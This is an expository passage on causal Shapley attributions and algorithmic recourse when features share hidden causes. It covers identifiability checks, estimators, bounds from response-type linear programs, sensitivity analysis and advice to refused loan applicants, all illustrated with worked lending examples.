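The two tests give different results on the napkin graph (grades W → degree Z → income X → repayment Y, with W ↔ X and W ↔ Y). Income fails the single-variable test, so the graph fails the condition of Jung and colleagues. But each of the three single-feature interventions is identifiable, so all eight coalition values are identifiable too.

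Suppose an applicant has good grades, a degree and a high income. In addition to the earlier figures for this graph, 38.5% of applicants repay. Adjusting for grades gives a repayment rate of 50% if everyone had a degree and 30% if nobody did.

| What the intervention sets | Method | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read from the records | 38.5% |
| Good grades | Front-door adjustment, through the degree | 46% |
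| A degree, with or without grades | Back-door adjustment for grades | 50% |
| A high income, with or without the others | Ratio of two sums | 60% |

The 46% is the weighted average 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%, because 80% of people with good grades get a degree. Averaging over the six possible orders gives income 14.5 percentage points of credit, the degree 4.5 and grades 2.5. These add up to 21.5, the difference between 60% and 38.5%.

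This example attributes the real outcome, but the test works the same way for a model's output. For instance, the last variable in the chain could be savings, and the lender might want to explain a score based on savings alone.

The two tests will rarely give different results for a given feature, since cases like the napkin graph were very rare in the random graphs of Plečko and colleagues. The larger obstacle is that every feature has to pass. If each of 20 features had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, all 20 would pass only 12% of the time.

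### When one feature fails

Both tests check the identifiability of each coalition value separately, but an attribution is a weighted sum of these values. A sum can be identifiable even if some of its terms aren't.

Suppose a lottery decides who gets a place on a job-training course. Training affects income, income affects savings, and the lender's score is just the applicant's savings. Income and savings share a hidden cause, so the average score under do(income) is not identifiable. But once an intervention has set income, training makes no difference to savings. The values for {income} and {training, income} are therefore equal, and they cancel out in the credit for training. All that remains is

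credit for training = ⅓ · [ v({training}) − v(∅) ]

Because of the lottery, v({training}) is the average score of people with the applicant's training status. The lender can therefore compute the credit for training, but not the credit for income.

Witter and colleagues prove only that a failed check rules out the attribution of the feature that fails, although they word their theorem as if it ruled out every feature's. This example shows that other features' attributions can still be computed from observational data. An analyst whose graph fails the check can therefore see which terms cancel before giving up on every feature.

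### Sets that share a value

In the napkin graph, the eight coalitions have only four different values, because setting a feature makes no difference if other members of the coalition already block all of its routes to the outcome. Parafita and colleagues call a coalition irreducible if no member is redundant in this way. An analyst can remove the redundant members from any coalition and, if the resulting irreducible coalition has already been evaluated, reuse its value.

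As random graphs grew to 20 features, the share of sets that still needed evaluating approached the probability of an arrow between any two variables. When that probability was 0.1, about 90% of the evaluations were unnecessary. The savings were smaller in a test with 100 features, where random orders seldom lead to the same irreducible set twice, and explaining one case took 21 minutes instead of 26.

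Witter and colleagues use the same idea in an exact method. Their algorithm starts from the full set of d features and removes one at a time, reaching every irreducible set without listing all 2^d coalitions. The number of irreducible sets ranges from roughly d, as in a chain, to 2^d.

If there are too many irreducible sets to evaluate, their method samples distinct ones and estimates the rest. They tested it on graphs learned from public datasets. When it evaluated half the irreducible sets, it reduced the median error of one standard estimator by a factor of 80 but increased that of another. When it evaluated all of them, the answers were exact up to rounding. The learned graphs had no hidden causes, and errors were measured against a fitted model, so these figures show how accurate the computation is, not whether the attributions describe the real world.

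The savings disappear if every feature has its own arrow to the output, because no feature can then block another's direct path. This is usually the case when the model being explained uses all of its features.

### Three ways to estimate a coalition value

An identification formula contains probabilities and averages that the analyst has to estimate. Jung and colleagues adapt three standard estimators to do-Shapley values. The earlier drug example, in which doctors treated 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the others, shows how these estimators work.

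The weighting estimator keeps only the records that match the intervention and weights each by the inverse of its probability of matching. A treated patient without hypertension counts ten times, because doctors treated only one in ten such patients, while a treated patient with hypertension counts 1.11 times. Weighting gives the correct survival rate of 25% instead of the misleading 74%. When an intervention sets several features that affect one another, the weight is a product of one factor per feature, each the inverse of the probability of that feature's value given everything earlier in the causal order.

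The regression estimator instead predicts the outcome from the recorded variables. If no feature affects another, the analyst sets the features in S to their chosen values in every record and averages the predictions. If features affect one another, the analyst works backwards through the causal order. They predict the outcome from the last feature in S and everything before it, insert the chosen value for that feature, and then use the prediction as the outcome for the previous feature in S.

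The doubly robust estimator starts with the regression's prediction and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors. Suppose the analyst leaves hypertension out of the regression and predicts 74% survival for everyone who takes the drug. The weights are still correct, so the weighted errors average −49 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 25%. If the regression is right but the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each group of patients, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

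When both parts are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. This helps with flexible machine-learning methods, whose errors often shrink slowly as the number of records N grows. If each error shrinks like N^(−1/4), their product shrinks like N^(−1/2). With 10,000 records, N^(−1/4) is 0.1 and N^(−1/2) is 0.01.

Jung and colleagues fit a model on one half of the records, evaluate it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results, so that no model is evaluated on the data it was fitted to. They also average over a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. The error from this sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled.

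### How well the estimators work

Jung and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data from three graphs: the three-feature graph above, the same graph without the hidden cause, and one that keeps the hidden cause but has no arrows between features. They ran each experiment 50 times with 100 to 1,000 records, using 20 random orders.

The three estimators performed about equally well under ordinary conditions. When Jung and colleagues added errors that shrank at a rate of N^(−1/4) to the fitted quantities, the doubly robust estimator converged fastest and varied least. It also converged when they deliberately misspecified either the regression or the weights.

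They then compared how the doubly robust estimator and conditional Shapley values ranked the features. The table shows the correlation of each ranking with the true do-Shapley ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Graph | Doubly robust do-Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| With the hidden cause | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| Without the hidden cause | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| Hidden cause, but no arrows between features | 0.93 | 0.52 |

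Conditional Shapley values did even worse without the hidden cause, so confounding can't be the only problem. Another is that conditioning on an effect gives it credit for its causes. For the person with all three features equal to 1, the equations with the hidden cause imply these exact attributions:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| do-Shapley | 1.37 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Conditional Shapley | 1.14 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

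X₂ has the smallest weight in the outcome and affects no other feature. But X₂ = 1 is evidence that X₁ and X₃ are also 1, so conditioning moves X₂ from last place to second.

The correlations are a crude measure. With three features and no ties, two rankings can only have a correlation of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the figures in the table must be averages. These figures show that the two kinds of attribution can differ greatly, but not how often they would differ on real data.

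A more important gap is that Jung and colleagues prove their results about the estimators' errors only for Markovian graphs and for graphs where no feature affects another or shares a hidden cause with the outcome. These results don't cover the three-feature graph with the hidden cause. The researchers knew of no estimator that works for every graph meeting their condition, and could use theirs on this one only because its formulas happen to have a suitable form.

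The theory thus allows hidden causes only when the features don't affect one another. In that case, the lender could compute the do-Shapley values of a model's output just by overwriting input fields. When features both affect one another and share hidden causes, the only evidence for these estimators comes from one simulated graph.

A further simulation, based on the subscription business described earlier, doesn't fill this gap. In the version with hidden variables, Jung and colleagues also removed sales calls, product need and monthly usage from the equation for renewal, so need could no longer confound the effect of discounts on renewal.

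### Fitting one causal model

Different coalitions can require different formulas, as in the napkin graph, and deriving and programming thousands of them is impractical. Parafita and colleagues instead fit a single structural causal model and simulate every intervention in it.

The analyst supplies the graph, and a neural network learns the equations. The model represents each bidirected edge as a hidden variable with arrows to both features. Training adjusts the network to make the observed records as probable as possible. Because the hidden variables are unobserved, training estimates this probability by averaging over many random draws of them.

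To find a coalition value, the analyst then:

1. draws values for the hidden variables and the other unmeasured inputs;
2. computes the features in causal order, replacing those in S with the applicant's values;
3. feeds the completed record into the model that needs explaining;
4. repeats this many times and averages the outputs.

The fitted hidden variables need not resemble the real ones. Parafita and colleagues use a standard normal distribution for them, whatever their true distribution. By the definition of identifiability, a fitted model that has the right graph and reproduces the data perfectly must yield the correct value for any identifiable effect, even if its equations are wrong.

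The test used simulated data with five features, where X and B share a hidden cause and X affects B through another feature, A. Running the ID algorithm on all 32 coalitions first showed that every one was identifiable. This graph also meets the simpler condition of Jung and colleagues, so it is not among the hardest cases.

Over 30 repetitions with 1,000 records each, the most flexible of three model types had the best fit to the data and the most accurate attributions. A linear model did worse on both. Marginal Shapley values understated the contributions of A and B and overstated those of two other features. Parafita and colleagues generated the data from the same graph that they gave to the model, so the result supports the method for cases where the graph is correct and the model is flexible enough.

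Fitting can also be fast. For a linear simulation with 100 features, training took 16 seconds, and simulating interventions took most of the time. However, the method has no equivalent of double robustness. Parafita and colleagues call this a definite disadvantage compared with estimators based on formulas. An error in one fitted equation can also carry over into every feature downstream.

Parafita and colleagues also applied the method to real outcomes, including hourly bike rentals. The credits for such an outcome add up to the difference between two averages, so they don't fully account for the number of rentals in a particular hour. They prove that the remainder can be credited to noise in the outcome if that noise is simply added on and the outcome shares no hidden cause with the features. In the bike data, the hour of the day got the most credit and noise came second. They drew the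 graph themselves and present the results only as an illustration, since nobody knows the true attributions.

### A number for every question

A fitted model can simulate any intervention, so it returns a number even when the effect is not identifiable. For example, the lender's records are equally probable under the two bow models of income and savings, so training could produce either model.

Suppose the lender's score is income + 2 × savings, and an applicant's income is one unit above average. Income's credit is 2 under the model in which people save every extra pound, and 1 under the other. Simulating more interventions would make either number more precise, but would not show which one is right.

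Parafita and colleagues therefore require an identifiability check. They suggest checking each coalition as it comes up and stopping at the first failure, which could happen after hours of computation. An analyst can use the theorem of Witter and colleagues to do all the checks before training begins.

Fitting the model several times from different starting points is not a substitute. If the fits disagree even though each reproduces the data well, there is a problem. But agreement proves little, because the same network and training procedure may produce the same arbitrary answer every time.

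## What can an explanation say when the effect is not identifiable?

Even when the data don't determine an effect, they may limit it to a range. The lowest and highest values consistent with both the data and the graph are called bounds. An explanation can report these bounds instead of a single number that depends on which of many equally good models the software happened to fit.

### Bounds for a yes-or-no bow graph

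Suppose the lender records only whether each applicant has a high income and whether they have substantial savings. Income affects savings, and the two share a hidden cause. The records show these shares of all applicants:

| | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40% | 10% |
| High income | 10% | 40% |

If every applicant had a high income, between 40% and 90% of them would have savings. Half of the applicants already have a high income, so the intervention changes nothing for them, and those among them with savings make up 40% of all applicants. We haven't observed the other half with a high income, so anywhere from none to all of them might have savings if they had one, which adds between 0 and 50 percentage points.

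The same reasoning works for any bow graph with discrete variables:

P(y, x) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(y, x) + 1 − P(x)

In *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, Bellot (2026) credits these bounds to a 1990 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Their width is 1 − P(x), the share of people who had some other value of X, so they are narrow for common values and wide for rare ones. They are sharp, meaning that for each endpoint, some model with the right graph fits the data and attains that value. No analysis of the same data can therefore narrow them without a further assumption.

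### From an effect to an attribution

Now let the lender's score be 1 for applicants with savings and 0 for everyone else. The average score is 0.5. An applicant with a high income and savings scores 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the explanation has to divide that difference between the two features.

The only unknown coalition value is v({income}), the average score if everyone had a high income. As in the earlier example where the score was just savings, income gets half the difference between v({income}) and the average score, and savings get the rest.

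| | If v({income}) is 0.4 | If v({income}) is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to income | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Credit to savings | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The lender can't tell whether income's contribution was positive or negative. The contribution can be as low as minus half the share of applicants with a low income but some savings, and as high as half the share with a low income and no savings. This range always includes zero, so other figures wouldn't help.

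The bounds still show that savings mattered more than income for this applicant, however strong the hidden cause is, because savings get at least 0.30 and income at most 0.20. An explanation should report the two ranges together and state that the credits must add up to 0.5. Otherwise, a reader might wrongly conclude that income could get 0.20 while savings got 0.55.

With more features, several coalition values may be unknown at once. An analyst could bound each one separately and combine the extremes, but the range may be too wide because those extremes may not all occur in the same model. Sharp bounds require minimising and maximising the whole attribution over the models that fit.

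### Response types and a linear program

*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) makes the search through all those models finite for discrete variables, even though a hidden cause could be anything. However complicated the hidden causes of savings are, they can only determine how a person's savings respond to income. There are four possible responses: the person has savings always, never, only with a high income, or only with a low income. A response-function variable records which response applies to each person.

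With two incomes and four responses, there are eight types of applicant. Each group in the records is a mixture of two types.

| Observed group | Share | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, no savings | 40% | Never, or only with a high income |
| Low income, savings | 10% | Always, or only with a low income |
| High income, no savings | 10% | Never, or only with a low income |
| High income, savings | 40% | Always, or only with a high income |

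The unknowns are the shares of the eight types. None can be negative, and the two shares in each row must add up to the observed one. The quantity to bound is the total share of people whose response is "always" or "only with a high income". The problem is a linear program because the constraints and this total are plain sums of unknowns. Standard software finds the total's exact minimum and maximum, here 0.4 and 0.9. An attribution is a weighted sum of quantities like this one, so the same program can bound it directly.

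The number of types grows very quickly, however. A variable with k values, whose measured causes have m combinations of values, has k^m possible types (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*). A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes has 2³², or more than four billion. The analyst also has to group continuous features into categories first, unless they add assumptions about the features' equations.

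### When only some pairs share a hidden cause

If a single hidden cause can affect every variable, any mixture of response types is possible and the program is linear. Now suppose the graph is the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with X₁ ↔ X₂ and X₂ ↔ X₃, but no bidirected edge between X₁ and X₃. The response types of X₁ and X₃ are then independent, so the share of people with a given pair of these types must equal the product of the two types' shares. This constraint multiplies unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

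Products also make the search harder because a mixture of two valid models may not be valid. For example, if everyone in one population has type A for both variables and everyone in another has type B for both, the types are independent within each population. In an equal mixture of the two, however, knowing one type reveals the other. An optimiser can therefore get stuck at a local optimum.

An analyst can solve the linear program without using the missing bidirected edge, but the resulting bounds, though valid, may be wider than necessary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose using the edge's absence, but their formula makes the types of X₁ and X₃ independent among people with the same type for X₂. Two separate hidden causes instead imply that the types of X₁ and X₃ are independent in the population as a whole, which is the condition Bellot uses.

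Bellot's criterion settles when one linear program gives sharp bounds, for graphs with at most two hidden causes in each confounded component. The chain qualifies. X₁ has no measured causes, so its type is just its value, and the data show how common each value is. One factor in every product is then a known number, and the constraint becomes linear after all. More generally, the criterion has three conditions:

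- in every component that the program has to model, there is a single hidden cause, or one of the two reaches every variable that has a measured cause;
- the quantity to bound doesn't multiply unknowns from different components;
- the components left out of the program don't restrict the data in ways that the program would miss.

If all three conditions hold, a single linear program gives sharp bounds for any data in which every combination of values occurs. If any condition fails, there are some data for which the program does not give sharp bounds.

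Using the missing edges can narrow the bounds considerably. In one of Bellot's examples, X affects W, W affects Y, and only X and W share a hidden cause. The probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is then between 0.47 and 0.57. If all three variables could share a hidden cause, the range would be 0.27 to 0.77. A model's output, like Y in this example, never shares a hidden cause with the model's inputs.

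The gain is smaller for the chain with two hidden causes. Treating them as separate leaves the bounds on one effect at 0.35 to 0.85, but narrows the bounds on the sum of two effects from 0.75–1.60 to 0.80–1.60. Bounds on an attribution could therefore improve even when the bounds on each coalition value don't.

Bidirected edges between each pair of three variables don't show whether all three share one hidden cause or each pair has its own. The criterion covers the first case but not the second, which puts three hidden causes in one component. The analyst therefore has to specify which case the edges represent.

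### Trained networks and information theory

Solving a new optimisation problem for every question is slow. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) instead train a neural network to estimate the bounds. They draw random causal models, simulate a dataset from each, calculate the true answer to a causal question, and train the network to predict that answer from the dataset. Because the answer can differ between models that produce the same data, the network learns to output a distribution over answers, whose lowest and highest values approximate the bounds.

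This requires training examples that cover every kind of model that could have produced the data. Bellot and Dhir prove that theirs do when the variables are discrete. Most earlier networks of this type are for identifiable effects. In *Causal Foundation Models*, a practical introduction to these networks, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) concentrate on the case where there is no hidden confounding, an assumption they describe as untestable in practice.

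In tests with two binary variables and 400 records, the network's intervals had an average width of 0.63, the same as those from an existing sampling method. The network took 25 milliseconds and the sampling method about 1.5 seconds. But simple formulas already give the bounds in this case, so the tests don't show how well the network would do on harder graphs. The theoretical guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that has learned its task perfectly. The shape of the distribution between the bounds also depends on how the researchers sampled the training models, so its peak isn't necessarily the most likely answer.

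In *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung and Kang (2026) prove limits on how much the outcomes observed among people who already have the value x can differ from the outcomes under do(x). If the share of people with that value, P(x), is large, the two can't be very different. The paper gives limits for several measures of this difference. The limit for total variation means that no event's probability can differ by more than 1 − P(x).

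Half of the lender's applicants are high earners, and 80% of high earners have savings, so total variation limits v({income}) to between 0.3 and 1. The tightest of the five measures gives about 0.33 to 0.97. Both ranges are wider than the simple range of 0.4 to 0.9.

Jung and Kang intend their method mainly for outcomes with no upper limit, such as savings in pounds. For such outcomes, the people who weren't observed with a high income could have any average savings if their income were high, so the data alone can't give a finite bound on the overall average. Their optimisation problem also has no finite answer. The finite intervals in their simulations must therefore come from the limited range of the sample and of the functions they fitted.

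### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

The simple bounds allow for hidden causes of any strength. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion.

One measure of strength is a number Λ, which Bellot takes from a 2006 paper by Zhiqiang Tan. It limits how far the odds of a high income for any response type can differ from the odds for the whole population. In the lender's records, the overall odds are 1 to 1. If Λ is 2, the odds for each type are between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, which is a chance of between 33% and 67%. If Λ is 1, the hidden cause has no influence.

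Applying Bellot's formulas to the lender's records gives these bounds:

| Λ | Chance of a high income, by type | v({income}) | Credit to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 0.60 to 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0 to 0.19 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.40 to 0.90 | −0.05 to 0.20 |

Income's credit can be negative only if Λ is above 4. Applicants who would have savings if their income were high would then need a more than 80% chance of having a high income, and all other applicants a less than 20% chance. A lender who finds such a sharp division implausible can say that income's contribution was positive and state exactly what someone who disagrees would have to believe.

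The lender can't determine Λ from its records, but it could compare Λ with the influence of a recorded cause. If having a degree only doubles the odds of a high income, a hidden cause would have to be unusually strong to more than quadruple them. This is an argument from analogy, though, and the hidden cause may be more important than any recorded one.

The choice of measure also affects the computation. Tan's measure compares each type with the observed odds, which keeps the program linear. Paul Rosenbaum's older measure compares types with one another, so the program again contains products of unknown shares.

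### What more data or stronger assumptions can add

The most convincing remedy is an experiment like the random pay rises mentioned earlier, which would narrow the range of 0.4 to 0.9 to a single number plus sampling error. It would still be uncertain whether the people in the experiment resemble loan applicants, and whether a pay rise in an experiment affects savings as an ordinary one does. Such experiments are expensive and often impossible. They also measure only average effects, which may not be enough to advise a particular applicant. Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues (2025), in *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer*, combine experimental and observational data to bound individual-level quantities.

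An instrument, like the random assignment in the earlier drug trial, influences X but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. In Bellot's example, a randomised offer encourages people to enrol in a programme. Assuming the offer is an instrument narrows the range for the probability of a good outcome if everyone enrolled, from between 0.15 and 0.71 to between 0.28 and 0.62. The narrower range stays the same if the offer and enrolment share a hidden cause, as long as that cause doesn't also affect the outcome.

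The lender might use the job-training lottery from the earlier example as an instrument for income. The lottery is random, but if the course also taught people to budget, the lottery would affect savings not only through income, and the bounds could be wrong.

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden cause, such as parents' occupations for family background. Jung and Kang cite work by Ghassami and colleagues that uses proxies to bound average effects for outcomes with a limited range. The assumed relationship between the proxy and the hidden cause is difficult to defend because nobody has measured the hidden cause. Jung and Kang also observe that valid instruments and proxies are often unavailable.

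Assumptions about the equations can narrow the range of possible credit without new data. Suppose a high income never prevents anyone from having savings. This rules out the response "only with a low income", so the 10% of applicants who have savings on a low income would also have them on a high one. Then v({income}) is at least 0.5, and income's credit is between 0 and 0.20. If we also assume that low earners would be no more likely to have savings on a high income than today's high earners are, v({income}) is at most 0.8, and the credit is between 0 and 0.15.

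Either assumption could fail, though both sound mild. Someone who gets a better job might move to an expensive city and spend their savings on a flat. And if today's high earners save less because they come from well-off families and expect an inheritance, low earners given the same pay might save more than those high earners do.

Stronger assumptions, such as linear equations with no hidden common causes, reduce the range to a single number. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that real settings typically violate such assumptions, and that relying on them makes conclusions less credible. Two analysts who choose different assumptions can get different precise answers from the same records, while the wider range would have included both.

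### Published bounds on attributions

No bounds on do-Shapley values under hidden confounding appear to have been published, although the lender's example needs only Manski's bounds and Shapley's formula. Several papers address similar problems. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide confounding bias among recorded variables, but assumes that no confounder is unmeasured. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) reports bounds on how much race, sex and education explain an outcome. For people aged 25 to 29, the range for race is 0.009 to 0.967. The range is wide because the analysis drops an assumption about how one person's outcomes under different conditions are related, not because of hidden common causes, and the upper bounds are generally not sharp.

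The nearest work, *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025), bounds how important a feature would be to the best possible predictor if it could also use variables missing from the data. For each value of the missing variables, that predictor reduces to a rule that uses only recorded features. The user supplies a limit on how badly any of these rules would predict outcomes for the whole population. All the rules are then among the models within this limit, so the method finds the feature's lowest and highest importance across those models. It widens this range to allow for sampling error and for differences between the groups that the missing variables define.

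In tests on four partly simulated datasets, the bounds contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, which was the target. Donnelly and colleagues gave the method the correct values for the limit on prediction errors and the allowance for group differences. In practice, users have to guess both, so the method is a form of sensitivity analysis.

They also applied it to credit data, where an external risk score was important to every model with accuracy close to the best, 71%. Once they allowed models with 68% accuracy, the range included one that didn't depend on the score. They conclude that other features could easily replace it, but nobody has found such a feature, so the analysis shows only that the data don't rule this out.

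Donnelly and colleagues say that their approach also works for conventional Shapley attributions, though their experiments use a simpler measure. With either measure, the bounds describe how much a feature helps predict the outcome, not what would happen to a prediction if someone changed the feature in the world.

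## What does hidden confounding do to advice on changing a decision?

Recourse is advice on what a person could do to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) splits a refused loan applicant's problem into two questions: which features would have led to approval, and which actions would have produced those features. The lender can answer the first by running its model on other inputs, but the answer to the second depends on how the features affect one another.

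Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5. If spending stayed the same, a pay rise of 0.5 would be enough. But if people spend half of every extra unit they earn, the applicant needs a rise of 1, and if they spend all of it, no rise is large enough.

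### A question about one person

The average effect of a pay rise doesn't tell this applicant what a pay rise would do for them. Theirs is a counterfactual question, and anyone who knows the equations can answer it in three steps:

1. Infer the person's unmeasured inputs from their features.
2. Replace the equation for the feature that the action changes.
3. Recompute everything downstream, keeping the inferred inputs.

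Suppose savings = 0.5 × income + U, with income, savings and U all measured from their averages. An applicant with an income of −2 and savings of 1 must have U = 2. If their income rose to 0, their savings would be 2, whereas average savings would be 0 if everyone's income were 0. The applicant's savings would be above average because they are unusually thrifty, and the calculation keeps their U at 2 when their income changes.

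The first step has to use the features as they were before the action. Plečko and colleagues describe a model that approves people who have at least three of four features. An applicant with none of them acquires the first and fourth. Only people with the first feature can have the third, and half of them do, so the applicant has a 50% chance of gaining it and being approved. Calculating the approval rate after the action among people who still lack the second and third features would instead give zero, because it excludes everyone who gained the third feature.

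### Two models that give opposite advice

In practice, nobody knows the equations. Plečko and colleagues show with two models that this can make a counterfactual unidentifiable even without hidden common causes. Let X be 1 if a person has taken a training course and 0 otherwise, and let W be that person's income. These labels are invented. The lender approves anyone whose W is at least 1. The unmeasured input U is standard normal and independent of X.

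- Model 1: W = U without the course, and 1 + U with it.
- Model 2: W = U without the course, and 1 − U with it.

U and −U have the same distribution, so the two models produce the same records. They also produce the same results in any experiment. For example, if everyone took the course, half would be approved in both models.

An applicant who hasn't taken the course and has an income of 0.5 must have U = 0.5. The course would raise their income to 1.5 in model 1 and leave it at 0.5 in model 2. The models make different predictions for every refused applicant who hasn't taken the course. In model 1, the course works for those with a positive U, and in model 2 it works for those with a negative U. The lender could tell the models apart only by seeing the same person with and without the course while U stayed the same.

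The graph here is the chain X → W → decision, which is Markovian, so every intervention's effect is identifiable. The lender can find out what share of people would be approved if everyone took the course, but not which refused applicants the course would help, or even how many. Those applicants make up about 34% of people in model 1 and 50% in model 2.

### Early methods

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee that an action will work if it affects other features. They proposed two ways to give advice that will probably work.

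The first method assumes that each feature equals a function of its direct causes, plus an unmeasured input. This rules out model 2 and lets the analyst recover a person's unmeasured input by subtraction. To allow for uncertainty about the function, the method averages over many curves that fit the data.

The second drops that assumption and estimates how well an action works on average among people who share the features the action can't affect. In the course example, it would estimate a 50% chance for every refused applicant who hasn't taken the course.

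In a simulation with seven features and a simple loan model, advice based on a single fitted set of linear equations worked for 19% of people. Averaging over curves raised this to 100%. The second method reached 94%, but its advice required about a third more effort from applicants, because each action has to work for a whole group of similar people.

Both methods assume that no two features share a hidden cause. Karimi and colleagues left such causes to future work and suggested bounds as one option. The assumption is still common. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), for example, make it in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, where they look for advice that works under several candidate graphs.

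### A refused applicant

The yes-or-no records from the bow-graph example show how a hidden common cause affects advice on changing a decision. Half of the lender's applicants have a high income, and 80% of these have substantial savings, compared with 20% of low earners. The lender approves exactly those who have substantial savings. It has refused someone with a low income and no savings, and now advises them to find a better-paid job.

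Suppose first that income and savings share no hidden cause. The four possible responses of savings to income are then equally common among low earners and high earners. Several mixtures of responses fit the records, and these are the two extremes:

| When the person has savings | Mixture least favourable to the advice | Mixture most favourable to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 0% |
| Only with a high income | 60% | 80% |
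| Only with a low income | 0% | 20% |
| Never | 20% | 0% |

A low earner without savings must be in the second or fourth row. The better job leads to approval only for those in the second row, so the applicant's chance of approval is between 75% (60/80) and 100% (80/80). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this chance the probability of sufficiency and show that these bounds are sharp.

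Now suppose that family background affects both income and savings. A higher income may then affect the savings of low earners and high earners differently. If they earned more, all the low earners without savings might still have none, or all of them might have some, so the applicant's chance of approval could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The same records did limit the average effect to between 40% and 90%, but only because half of all applicants already have a high income, which the refused applicant lacks.

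An experiment with random pay rises would help here too. Suppose it showed that 60% of all applicants would have savings if everyone had a high income. Today's high earners with savings make up 40 of those 60 percentage points, so low earners must make up the other 20. Low earners with savings are 10% of applicants, so they can account for at most 10 points. The remaining 10 to 20 points come from low earners without savings, who are 40% of applicants. The refused applicant's chance is therefore between 25% and 50%.

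The lender could also assume that a high income never prevents anyone from having savings.

| Information about income and savings | Chance of approval | Chance if a high income never prevents savings |
|---|---|---|
| Records, no hidden common cause | 75% to 100% | 75% |
| Records, possible hidden common cause | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Records and experiment, possible hidden common cause | 25% to 50% | 25% |

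The extra assumption reduces the applicant's chance to the lower bound wherever it has any effect, even though it sounds favourable to the advice. It has no effect when only records are available and there may be a hidden cause.

### Recommending only what the lower bound supports

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first causal recourse method that allows hidden common causes. For each possible action, the method keeps features that are not downstream of the action at the applicant's own values. It then uses a linear program like the one described earlier to bound the model's expected output after the action, across every combination of response types that fits the applicant. The lender can recommend the action that takes the least effort among those whose lower bound is above the approval threshold of 0.5, or show the applicant the bounds and effort for every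 action.

Under this rule, the lender wouldn't tell the refused applicant to look for a better-paid job, because the lower bound is 0. It could tell them to build up savings, since savings affect no other feature and the model approves everyone who has them, but this advice may be harder to follow. A lower bound of 0 isn't evidence that a better job would fail, and the lender should not present it as such.

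When every pair of features may share a hidden cause, the bounds don't depend on the lender's records. Each combination of response types produces exactly one set of observed features. The records determine how many people have the applicant's features, but not how response types are distributed among those people. They could all have the combination for which the action works worst. The lower bound is therefore the worst result any combination could produce, and an action passes only if it would work whatever the applicant's response types are. That can happen if, for example, the model approves high earners even when they have no savings.

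The records become useful when the graph rules out some hidden common causes. In the refused applicant's case, ruling out the only hidden common cause raised the lower bound from 0 to 75%. But the method then guarantees success only on average. Suppose an action would lead to a score of 1 for 40% of people like the applicant and 0.2 for the other 60%. The average is 0.52, so the action passes, although the model would still refuse most of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention that one could bound the worst outcome instead of the average.

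If the graph rules out only some of the hidden causes, the optimiser can stop short of the true minimum, as explained earlier, and report a lower bound that is too high. The lender may then recommend an action that it should have withheld.

The method is practical only for a few discrete features with a few values each, because the number of response types grows so fast. There is little evidence that it produces useful advice. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say they found some actions with a lower bound above 0.5 in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

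### When conditions change before the second attempt

The calculations for the refused applicant assume that the applicant's unmeasured inputs stay the same. Karimi and colleagues had already noted that some might change between loan applications, and Plečko and colleagues build their approach around this possibility. Their example is a student who fails an exam and resits it two weeks later, when their ability will be the same but their sleep and stress may have changed.

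In their example, the score is 2 × ability − stress + sleep, plus 1 if the student attended office hours, and the pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep are independent standard normal variables. One student didn't attend and scored 0. If nothing else changed, attending would raise the score to 1, enough to pass. But if stress and sleep are drawn afresh for a resit, the chance of passing after attending is only 50%. The same equations imply a 29% chance of passing the resit without attending, so a university that credited its advice with every later pass would overstate the benefit.

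This change of question also makes paired records useful. A lender can't observe one person with and without an action at the same moment, but it can record the same person before and after it. In the training example, such records could distinguish the two models if U mostly stays the same, whereas unpaired records could not, however many there were. Applicants with an income of 0.5 before the course would then tend to have about 1.5 afterwards in model 1, and about 0.5 in model 2.

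Without paired records, the analyst needs an assumption that Plečko and colleagues call post-recourse stability. It has two parts:

- For features that are not downstream of the action, the unmeasured inputs stay the same.
- For downstream features, the permanent part of each input, such as ability, stays the same, and the changeable part is drawn again from the same distribution as before.

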